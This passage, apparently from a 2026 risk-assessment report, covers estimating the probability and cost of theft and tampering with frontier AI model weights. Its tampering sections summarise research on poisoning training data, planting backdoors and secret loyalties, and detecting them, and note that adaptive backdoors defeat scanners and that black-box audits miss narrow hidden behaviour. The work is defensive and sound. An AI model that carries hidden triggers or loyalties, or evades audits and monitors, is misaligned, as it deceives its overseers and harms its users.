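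Data is scarcest for the third step. Murray and colleagues found that even in ordinary cybercrime, attackers mostly reveal only their successes, and different sources give widely different values for the same statistic. Attackers also change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly only steals them, so a model of its old method includes a step it now often skips. SaferAI fills the gaps with past cases and expert review, but an estimate for theft of weights would have to rely almost entirely on expert review.

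The method paper's fourth step requires tests that the best models have not yet mastered, because a test that every new model passes cannot distinguish between them. The newest models have already mastered AISI's Zero Energy range. The companion study used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Its estimates for the "state of the art" level are now out of date because they reflect what models could do in late 2025.

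In the fifth step, the core of the method, SaferAI takes about five tasks of increasing difficulty and asks the experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve a given task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but none of the harder ones. The experts then estimate each factor for attackers who have that model. Joining up the answers gives a curve that relates test score to, for example, the probability of getting into a network. When a new model comes out, an assessor can read the probability off the curve without asking the experts again.

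The same approach could work for a control. Suppose experts judge that a leading state group (OC4) has a 30% chance of success if the developer takes 24 hours to revoke a stolen account, and a 20% chance if it takes 8 hours. Cutting the time from 24 to 16 hours would then reduce the chance to about 25%. With an average of two such attempts a year, the developer's annual probability of theft would fall from 45% to 39%. These figures are invented, but a security team choosing between projects would want this kind of estimate.

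Security controls interact more than this example allows. Quick revocation matters less if two people have to approve every copy of the weights. SaferAI assigns one test to each factor, because two tests with five levels each would require 25 estimates per factor instead of five. A way to handle theft with fewer estimates might be to describe five complete sets of defences and ask the experts about those. The developer would then have an estimate for each set, but would not know which controls accounted for the differences between them.

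Answering the questions already takes experts a lot of time. The ransomware model for small firms has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert gave 50 estimates, with reasons, in each of two rounds. SaferAI reduced the work by not asking how AI would change steps whose baseline chance of success was at least 85%, since those chances could not rise much. Even so, only nine of the 43 experts it approached agreed to take part.

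### From best guesses to a distribution

SaferAI collects the estimates with a version of the Delphi method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each factor, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their answers in a session led by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, and revise their estimates privately.

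An expert's best guess is usually the value she thinks most likely, which can be far from the average that the calculation needs. For quantities such as the number of attempts, SaferAI fits a PERT distribution, whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks that two serious attempts a year is most likely, but anything from 0 to 16 is possible, the average is (0 + 8 + 16) / 6 = 4. An assessor who entered her best guess of two would halve the estimated rate of theft. (SaferAI fits the lower and upper limits to the range and confidence that the expert states, so they need not equal her lowest and highest values.)

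The result must also reflect the experts' disagreements. In each round of the simulation, SaferAI picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. Suppose Carla expects one attempt a year with a 5% chance of success, and David expects four with a 25% chance each. Carla's rate is 0.05 thefts a year and David's is 1.0, so the average is 0.525. If the assessor averaged the inputs first, she would get 2.5 attempts with a 15% chance each, or 0.375 thefts a year. Experts who expect many attempts may well also expect strong attackers, and averaging the inputs separately loses that connection.

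In this example, Carla's estimate of the annual probability is 5% and David's is 63%, which combine to 34%. A developer that saw only the combined figure might mistake it for a consensus. It would learn more from seeing both estimates, and still more from asking why David expects four times as many attempts.

The simulation also has two known gaps, both of which tend to make its estimate too low. Murray and colleagues do not let the number of attackers depend on the chance of success, though an easier target would presumably attract more of them. They also leave out a term for routes to success that nobody thought of. If the known routes give a state a 28% chance of stealing the weights and there is an independent 5% chance that some unknown route works, the total is about 32%. This second gap matters more for attackers whose methods are secret.

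### Bayesian networks

SaferAI connects its factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. Every node has a table or formula that gives its probabilities for each state of the nodes that point to it. A computer can then use evidence about one node to update the probabilities of the others.

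Suppose, for example, that the two overlapping alarms both depend on two possible causes, a theft and a planned transfer of the model. A theft is under way in 2% of months, as before, and the developer makes a planned transfer in 7%. Each alarm has a 90% chance of going off if there is a theft, a planned transfer, or both, and a 4% chance otherwise. Given which causes are present, the alarms are independent.

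| What the team knows | Probability of theft (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| Both alarms went off | 22% |
| Both went off, and there was a planned transfer | 2% |
| Both went off, and there was no planned transfer | 91% |

The network gives the same 22% estimate as the likelihood ratio of 1.5. Unlike a single likelihood ratio for the pair of alarms, it also shows that the next step is to check the transfer schedule, because the result would move the estimate to either 2% or 91%.

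A clever thief would know the schedule and could steal the weights during a planned transfer. If half of all thefts happened during planned transfers, the probability of theft given two alarms and a planned transfer would be 13% instead of 2%. Leaving an arrow out of the diagram can therefore distort the estimate as much as a wrong number.

SaferAI's network could not handle this example. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the whole attack, but as Murray and colleagues point out, it lacks the information to infer one step from another. It works for forecasting next year's risk, but a team that has just found an intruder on one machine and wants to know whether the intruder has reached the weights would need a network that includes that information.

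SaferAI's network also has a type of node for routes that exclude each other, in addition to nodes for steps that must all succeed and routes that an attacker can try in parallel. This suits theft well, because an intruder might send the data out through a hidden network channel or have an insider carry it out on a drive, but trying one could expose the other. If the two routes have a 20% and a 10% chance of success, a thief who can try both has a 28% chance, while one who must choose has at most 20%.

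*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues for using Bayesian networks to set limits on AI risk because they can combine different kinds of evidence and work where data are scarce. It cites their use for ship collisions, for chains of accidents in industrial plants, and in a version of FAIR. Such a network gives an expert's opinion the weight of a number of observations, much like the 20 imagined attempts in the red-team example.

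Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. Their network links causes such as the AI model's command of language and the quality of the email filter to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They also collected evidence that could inform the network's nodes. In one experiment they cite, fully automated personal messages got 54% of recipients to click, about the same share as messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model recognised 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

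A developer could use such figures to estimate roughly how likely an attacker is to get a click. If its filter let through 2.75% of malicious messages, and 54% of the recipients clicked, each message sent would have about a 1.5% chance of getting a click. An attacker who wrote to 100 employees would have a 78% chance of at least one click, assuming that the messages succeed or fail independently. In practice, a filter that misses one message will probably miss similar ones, and a single alert employee can warn the rest. Even after a click, the attacker would still have much to do to reach the weights.

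Jackson and colleagues describe their networks as illustrative toys and conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. They also warn that security companies' reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand, and that someone has to keep revising both the network's structure and its numbers. Their paper shows how to organise the evidence about phishing, but it does not show that the resulting probability would be right. Estimating the probability of weight theft would need a larger network, and there would be less evidence for most of its nodes.

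### How SaferAI checked its experts

SaferAI ran several checks on the people and language models that supplied its numbers, including a test of whether experts knew when they were in a minority. An expert whose best guess is far from the group's average has some reason to doubt it and should give a wider range. For each of the nine experts, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence at all. Even a correlation of 1 would not show that anyone was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

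In a second check, SaferAI tested whether an expert reviewer would approve estimates carelessly. It altered three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons for them, before he saw them, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one reviewer and ordinary cybercrime, which reviewers have experience with. A false number would be much harder to spot in an estimate of the chance that an intelligence service steals model weights.

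The experts agreed more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and they disagreed more about quantities as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Experts on weight theft would probably show the same pattern, in which case much of the uncertainty would come from how often attackers try.

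Because experts are scarce, SaferAI also had a language model play five security specialists with different backgrounds and averaged their answers. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

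The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because one model playing five roles varies less than five people do. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense when that AI can do everything the other can. In earlier tests, their estimates had closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. An assessor could reasonably use them to draft the step probabilities, but not to estimate attempt frequency.

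Espionage by a top state operation (OC5) is the closest of the nine scenarios to weight theft. In one of the strangest results, the simulated experts estimated that late-2025 AI would make such an operation less harmful than it would be without AI. One reason they gave was that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues found a second, more technical cause. The baseline had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges that cut off the tail and lowered the average. This result is not a good reason to think AI makes state espionage safer for its victims, but it does show that the method is least reliable for the attackers most relevant to weight theft.

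### Calibration on frequent events

Calibration matters more to an assessor than agreement between experts, but it is harder to measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Testing this takes many events. If she gives 200 events a 20% chance, about 40 should happen, and if 64 do, her probabilities are almost certainly too low. With only ten such forecasts, three events instead of the expected two would show nothing about her calibration.

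Thefts of weights will not provide such a test. At 0.2 thefts a year for each of five developers, it would take 40 years to collect 40 thefts, even if all of them became public. The alternative is to test forecasters on frequent events that come before a theft or resemble part of one:

- whether at least one employee will click in the next phishing exercise;
- whether a red team will gain administrative control within a week;
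- whether engineers will close a critical flaw within 24 hours;
- whether anyone will touch a honeypot in the next month.

Public forecasts of this kind already exist for software flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. Because it covers many flaws over a short period, anyone can soon check whether about a tenth of the flaws scored at 10% are exploited. A developer could use its forecasters' records on such questions to decide whose estimates of theft to give more weight.

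Cooke's method, one of the elicitation methods that Jackson and colleagues mention, similarly gives experts test questions whose answers the organisers already know, and weights the experts by their results. If Carla did so much better than David that she received 80% of the weight, their combined annual probability would fall from 34% to 17%. Because the weights can change the estimate this much, the test questions need to be relevant. An expert who is excellent at predicting phishing clicks may know nothing about the priorities of foreign intelligence services.

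Murray and colleagues propose two further tests of their method. They want to publish predictions before experiments that compare people's hacking performance with and without AI, and to compare their models with data from security companies. One model predicts that ransomware groups will each make substantially more attacks once AI masters BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for those companies to notice. The comparison will be hard to interpret because AI and the attackers are changing at the same time, but the absence of the predicted increase would still count against the model.

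For theft of weights, forecasts about the steps after the first break-in are the easiest to test, because a developer can have a red team attempt each step and compare the results. A red team cannot test a forecast of how many real attempts there will be, because the developer decides when the red team attacks. Forecasts of targeted phishing campaigns against staff are a partial substitute, but most such campaigns are unrelated to weights, and the operations most likely to succeed may not involve phishing.

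## Tampering with weights

A thief has to get terabytes of weights out of the developer's network before anyone stops the transfer. An intruder who only wants to alter the model takes nothing out, so the size of the file and the alarms on outbound traffic give no protection. The intruder needs to be able to change the stored weights, the training run or the training data. The damage builds up over time because the developer keeps running the altered model until somebody notices. A theft estimate covers none of this, so a developer has to estimate the probability of tampering separately.

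The likely attackers also differ between tampering and theft. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rate states as the most likely to attempt tampering, and insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely. They leave criminals out of the main threats because tampering earns little compared with ransomware or stolen weights. Reusing attempt frequencies from a theft estimate would therefore count many criminals who have little reason to tamper. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI systems that might interfere with the training of their successors. They thought current models probably lacked the ability to do this, but they wrote before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

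The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Such a strategy would lower the frequency of attempts at both theft and tampering.

### Three routes to an altered model

An intruder with write access to the stored weights can edit the file or swap it for another. Banerjee and Aarne think crude edits are easy to notice, because random changes make the model measurably worse than the checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) that developers save during training. They worry more about a swap, in which the attacker prepares an altered version separately. To make a convincing replacement, an outsider would probably have to steal the original first or do the work inside the developer's network, so a swap can be harder than theft.

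Someone with access to the training systems can instead change the training code or settings. The weights change constantly during training, so one more change doesn't stand out.

An attacker may be able to poison training data without breaking in. Developers collect much of the text for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from the public web, where anyone can post. The attacker can't control whether the poisoned text gets past the developer's filters or has the intended effect. The data for post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who may also be able to study the filters.

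Attackers may tamper with weights to sabotage a model, add a backdoor or instil a secret loyalty. Sabotage makes the model less capable, which ordinary performance tests tend to reveal. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a secret loyalty favours somebody's interests in many situations, without a fixed trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider the most sophisticated form of secret loyalty the most severe long-term threat.

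### Putting time into the calculation

The calculation for tampering has two more terms than the one for theft:

expected annual loss = attempt frequency × chance of a lasting alteration × chance of escaping checks × harm per day × days to discovery

A lasting alteration is one that still works in the finished model after all later training. As an invented example, suppose a developer faces 2 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of producing a lasting alteration, and checks before release miss half of the lasting alterations. The expected number of harmful alterations is then 0.1 a year. If an altered model does $2 million of harm a day and the developer discovers the problem after 30 days, each alteration costs $60 million.

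| Change to the example | Harmful alterations per year | Harm from each | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | $60 million | $6 million |
| Attempts double | 0.2 | $60 million | $12 million |
| Discovery takes 300 days | 0.1 | $600 million | $60 million |
| Discovery takes 300 days and daily harm keeps growing | 0.1 | $6 billion | $600 million |

Doubling any one term in the first three rows doubles the loss. Time to discovery matters more than the other terms because it can range from hours to years and is easier for the developer to influence than a foreign government's plans. The last row assumes that daily harm rises steadily from zero as more people use the model, but still totals $60 million over the first 30 days. Total harm then grows with the square of the time to discovery, so taking ten times as long to discover the tampering causes a hundred times the harm.

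The two terms for detection are also linked, because the alterations that escape the checks tend to stay hidden longest. Suppose half of all alterations are crude and would be discovered after 10 days of use, while the other half are subtle and would take 400 days. Without checks, the average harm is 205 days per alteration. A check that catches every crude alteration and no subtle one stops half of them but lowers the average only to 200 days, a reduction of about 2%.

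A backdoor does no harm until the attacker uses it, so a steady daily harm describes an unused one poorly. The longer it goes undiscovered, the more time the attacker has to use it. If the attacker has a 0.5% chance of using it each day, the chance that they use it at least once is 14% over 30 days and 78% over 300.

Some harm continues after tampering is discovered. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that plants subtle flaws in software for nine months before anyone notices. Its users then have to treat everything it wrote as suspect. Retiring an altered model may not help if it has already produced training data for the next one.

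### Hashes, records and logs

Each integrity indicator covers some of the routes better than others.

| Indicator | Altered stored weights | Interference during training | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Detect changes made after signing | No stable file to check | Detect only later changes to a stored dataset |
| Provenance records for checkpoints | Show which version should be in use | Help if someone can repeat the training | Help trace the source afterwards |
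| Access logs for training pipelines | Show who wrote to the file | Show unusual changes, but not misuse that looks like normal work | Cover internal datasets, not who posted text on the web |
| Behavioural tests | Detect lost ability and some hidden behaviour | Same | Same |

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret key so that others can verify that it came from the developer.

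A matching hash confirms that the file has not changed since signing, but it does not show that the file was clean when signed. If poisoned training data has put a backdoor into the weights, the developer signs the backdoored file, and it passes every later check. An intruder who obtains the signing key can also sign an altered file.

A developer that compares the weights on its servers with the signed hash every day should notice a swapped file within a day, provided that the intruder can't interfere with the comparison. Banerjee and Aarne would like hardware to enforce these checks. But if swaps account for a tenth of the expected loss from tampering, even perfect hash checks can't reduce that loss by more than a tenth.

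The weights keep changing during training, so there is no stable hash to compare them with. A full provenance record would contain the weights, data, settings and random numbers for every step, so that an auditor could repeat part of the training and compare the results. For a hypothetical 2-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps, the weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. Training also cannot currently be repeated exactly, so small differences between the original and the repeat would not prove tampering.

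Access logs help only if intruders can't edit them, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs. They also suggest planting known bad samples in the training data to see whether the filters catch them. If a filter that used to catch 98 of 100 planted samples now catches 60, somebody may have interfered with it. The test shows little about whether the filter catches poisoned data that doesn't resemble the samples.

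Filters would have to be extremely accurate to stop poisoning on their own. If an attacker needs 250 documents to reach the model and the filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to post 250,000. That is a lot for one person but perhaps not for a state that can write them with software. An attacker who finds a type of poisoned document that the filter always misses needs to post only 250.

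### How little poisoned data is enough

Researchers have been planting backdoors in AI models since at least 2017. The best-known study of backdoors in language models is Anthropic's 2024 sleeper agents paper, which found that safety training failed to remove backdoors the researchers had planted. Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

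Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a backdoor's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

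Gibberish does little harm and is easy to notice. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through a complete training process. The backdoor was a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

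When the trigger was text that can occur in an ordinary request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare trigger that the attacker would have to plant where the agent reads it, the figure was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses. They also performed about as well as clean models on capability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

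The main experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for only 1.4% of prompts, a result from a single training run. The two experiments differ in several ways, but an assessor should not assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

It is also unclear how these results carry over to frontier models. Hu and colleagues' success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models got larger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a milder effect, in which poisoned public discussions made models prefer one name to another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and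 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as model size. Extrapolating either trend to a model hundreds of times larger would be little better than guessing.

### How often tests find hidden behaviour

Testers who can only talk to a model may fail to detect tampering. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. Five standard questioning techniques never exposed it unless the testers knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest success rate was 17%.

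An AI monitor that read the training data picked out poisoned examples, but those examples made up at least 3% of the data, about 20,000 times their share of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got better results with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% with the investigator's best tool, which generates many varied prompts. These figures are probably too optimistic for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because some of the behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. The basic investigator found one behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and another in only 17, so repeating the same audit would help less than the average suggests.

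A developer can also inspect the weights. The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the tendency of backdoored models to repeat the data that planted the backdoor. It searches this leaked text for possible triggers, then ranks them by how strongly the model's attention focuses on them and how predictable they make its answers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty.

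The scanner missed 5 of the 41 models, or 12%. If an assessor gives a model a 5% chance of having a backdoor, a clean scan lowers it to about 0.6%, assuming any backdoor would be of the kind tested. Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code. If half of the plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, a clean scan lowers the probability only to 2.9%. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so both figures are uncertain for a frontier model.

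Attackers can also adapt to a known test. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small models. When Khilar trained backdoored models to defeat the method, it recovered none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The method also needs a clean earlier version of the same model, which a developer won't have if the model was poisoned during pretraining.

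Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models differ. For their four main backdoors, the difference was about 5 to 40 standard deviations larger on prompts with the trigger than on harmless ones. Attackers who tried to hide the difference weakened the backdoor. But the method can only flag prompts included in the test, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers.

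Khilar reviews mathematical proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test, at least in certain kinds of network. The proofs don't cover attackers who can only poison the training data. Hashes and weight inspection therefore complement each other. A hash check detects specially constructed weights if the attacker swaps them in after signing. It doesn't detect the effects of poisoned training data, but inspection may find traces of them in the weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, likewise calls for defences at every stage of the supply chain and describes detecting and removing backdoors as still difficult.

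Monitoring a model in use can catch a backdoor that testers missed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal signals very reliably predicted when a sleeper agent would misbehave. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. Both approaches could shorten the time to discovery once an attacker uses the backdoor, but neither can reveal one that is still dormant. The experiments on hidden behaviour measure the chance of escaping a particular test, not how many days an alteration would go undetected in a deployed frontier model.

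### Known cases

No developer seems to have publicly confirmed that an intruder altered a frontier model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. They cite only the researcher's own account, so this case of data poisoning is better treated as reported than confirmed.

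The lack of confirmed cases is even weaker evidence against tampering than against theft, because successful tampering goes unnoticed. If only one alteration in ten ever becomes public, the hypothetical 15 developer-years from the theft example are equivalent to 1.5 developer-years of full observation, and the 95% upper bound is 3.0 / 1.5 = 2 alterations per developer per year.

Developers can partly make up for this by checking integrity after every serious intrusion, whatever the intruder seemed to want. Signed hashes can quickly show whether anyone has changed the stored weights. Finding out whether the intruder changed training data takes longer, and a model trained on that data may already be in use.

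## What the weights are worth to their owner and to a thief

The first worked example assumed that a theft of weights costs the developer $2 billion. To improve on that figure, an assessor would need to estimate what the developer loses when somebody else gets a copy. Accountants value an intangible asset by what it would cost to recreate, what a buyer would pay for it, or what income it will earn. These methods give very different answers for weights, and none of them measures that loss. The thief's gain is a separate number that depends on who the thief is.

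### Cost, market price and income

The cost method is hard to apply even though developers know what they spent, because there is no agreed rule for how much of their spending on small experiments, failed runs, data and researchers belongs to one model. This makes figures like the $78 million reported for GPT-4 hard to interpret. DeepSeek reported a training cost of just $5.6 million, but US security agencies objected that this leaves out the true cost of data it obtained by distilling American models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Past spending can also overstate the cost of recreating a model, since a rival with newer chips and better methods could probably match the model for less a year later.

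Nobody seems to have openly sold the weights of a frontier model, so there are no comparable sales from which to estimate a market price. The price of a whole AI company is a poor substitute because the buyer also gets its staff, data centres, customers and future models. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he says he wrote hastily, Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but he doubts that the weights have much financial value when free models are only a few months behind.

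The income method is hard to apply because it requires dividing a company's revenue among the things that produce it. An AI company would have nothing to sell without its weights, its computing power, or the engineers who keep the service running, so one could credit all its revenue to any of the three. Crediting all three in full would count the revenue three times. Much of the revenue would also continue if the company lost any one model, because customers have contracts, habits and software built around the company's service.

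A more sensible approach is to estimate how much less the company would earn if it offered the best free model instead of its own. That difference, the premium, is the income that depends on having better weights than everyone else.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion developing a model, including $500 million on the final training run. The model earns $1 billion a month for eight months, until a successor replaces it. At release, $300 million of the monthly revenue is premium, and the premium falls steadily to zero over four months as free models catch up. The premium totals $300 million × 4 / 2 = $600 million.

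| Method (invented example, except Banerjee's guess) | Value of the weights |
|---|---|
| Cost of the final training run | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of all development | $2 billion |
| Market price, using Banerjee's guess | $0.1 billion |
| All income until the successor arrives | $8 billion |
| Premium over free models | $0.6 billion |

The largest figure is 80 times the smallest. If an assessor treated the value of the weights as the loss from a theft, the expected annual loss at the earlier rate of 0.2 thefts a year would range from $20 million to $1.6 billion.

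### Lost exclusivity and the four-month lead

A developer loses exclusivity when somebody copies its weights. In *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, a 2013 case about stolen mobile phone technology, a US court reasoned that secrecy had given Motorola a temporary monopoly. Competition would have eroded the extra profits if the secret had got out, although the technology would soon be obsolete anyway. Frontier weights fit this description well, but become obsolete faster.

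How much the owner loses depends on what the thief does. If an intelligence service runs the model quietly in its own data centre, the developer in the example may lose no sales. If a thief sells access and captures 5% of the $600 million premium, the developer loses $30 million. If a thief publishes the weights on release day, everyone gets a free model of the same quality and the developer loses the whole premium.

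Even that is far below $2 billion, so most of a loss that large would have to come from elsewhere, such as the investigation, new security measures or a delay to the next model. This does not include harm to people outside the company. Security work reportedly delayed Anthropic's next model by six weeks. If a theft caused the same delay at the example developer, and the developer lost its full premium for that time, it would lose about $0.4 billion, much more than it would lose to a thief selling access.

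The four months in the example come from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag the frontier by about that long. If the premium falls in a straight line, the part that remains after a given time is

remaining premium = $600 million × (1 − months since release / 4)²

The value of the lead varies with the square of the time remaining because the monthly premium and the number of months left both shrink. After two months, the lead has shrunk by half and its value has fallen by three-quarters.

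A slow transfer therefore uses up the commercial lead and gives the developer more time to notice the theft. The table assumes that the thief starts copying on release day and can use the model as soon as the copy is complete.

| Days needed to copy the weights | Premium remaining (invented example) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $590 million |
| 10 | $505 million |
| 30 | $340 million |
| 100 | $19 million |

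These figures are the most that a thief could compete for, since the developer keeps its own copy and most of its customers. They also depend heavily on the lag. AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind at hacking. With a seven-month lag and the same $300 million a month at release, a thief who needed 100 days would have about $295 million of premium left to compete for, instead of $19 million. The lag is also an average and can differ widely between abilities, so a stolen model might keep its lead in one field long after losing it in another.

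A year later, after its commercial lead has ended, the model can still do the same work, but anyone can download one as good.

### How courts have valued stolen secrets

US judges sometimes have to put a price on stolen technology, because federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains that a judge can estimate the loss from the fair market value of what the thief took, the cost of developing it, or how much the offence reduced its value. The judge can also use the loss the thief intended rather than the loss the thief caused, but since 2015 intended loss has meant financial harm the thief "purposely sought to inflict".

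Prosecutors have often argued for valuing stolen secrets at their development cost, and the resulting valuations differ as widely as those in the invented example. *United States v. Xue* concerned secrets stolen from the drug company GSK. Nobody disputed that GSK had suffered no actual loss, but the government put the loss above $550 million, while the defendants put it at zero. The judge refused to lengthen the sentence for any loss, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision in *USA v. Yu Xue* (2022).

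The same argument arose over trading software. According to the *Pu defense sentence memo*, all sides agreed that two financial firms had lost nothing, but the government claimed intended losses of $2.6 million and $10.1 million, based on the firms' development costs. Courts have found that intended loss need not equal development cost, according to Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities*.

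The best-known AI case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer mentioned earlier. Ding copied files about Google's AI chips, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* does not list model weights among the things he took. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

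That left the theft counts, for which the recommended sentence depended heavily on the value of the files. Prosecutors wanted nearly six years, according to Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026). The defence argued for a range of zero to six months, saying that Google had lost nothing and that nobody could show Ding meant to cause it financial harm. The defence also cited the judge's finding that Ding had never built a product from the documents and seemed unable to get his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

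On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day. He called zero to six months the standard range, apparently accepting the range that the defence had tied to a loss of zero, but thought it too lenient for the offence. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and a little over $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

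In October 2026, the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to him, including his start-up, over what it called "significant theft of trade secrets".

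An earlier theft of self-driving car secrets from Google ended with similar sums. Former Uber executive Anthony Levandowski received 18 months in prison and had to pay $756,499.22 in restitution and a $95,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

An assessor should not use these sums to estimate the cost of a theft of weights. Restitution repays a victim's proven losses, and Ding never put the files to successful use. A court might likewise find that someone who copied a frontier model and was caught before running it had caused almost no actual loss, even though the weights could have been worth billions to the right buyer. The judges' reasoning in these cases is still useful. They have repeatedly declined to treat what an owner spent on a secret as the owner's loss, and an assessor should be equally reluctant to do so.

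### What a thief can do with a copy

A stolen model is worth only what it gives a thief beyond the best model the thief could use anyway. Anyone can download a free model that is a few months old, so most of the value comes from the stolen model's lead over the free one or from having that particular model.

| Use | What the thief needs besides the weights | What ends the advantage |
|---|---|---|
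| Selling access | Large data centres and customers | A free model of equal quality, or a price cut by the developer |
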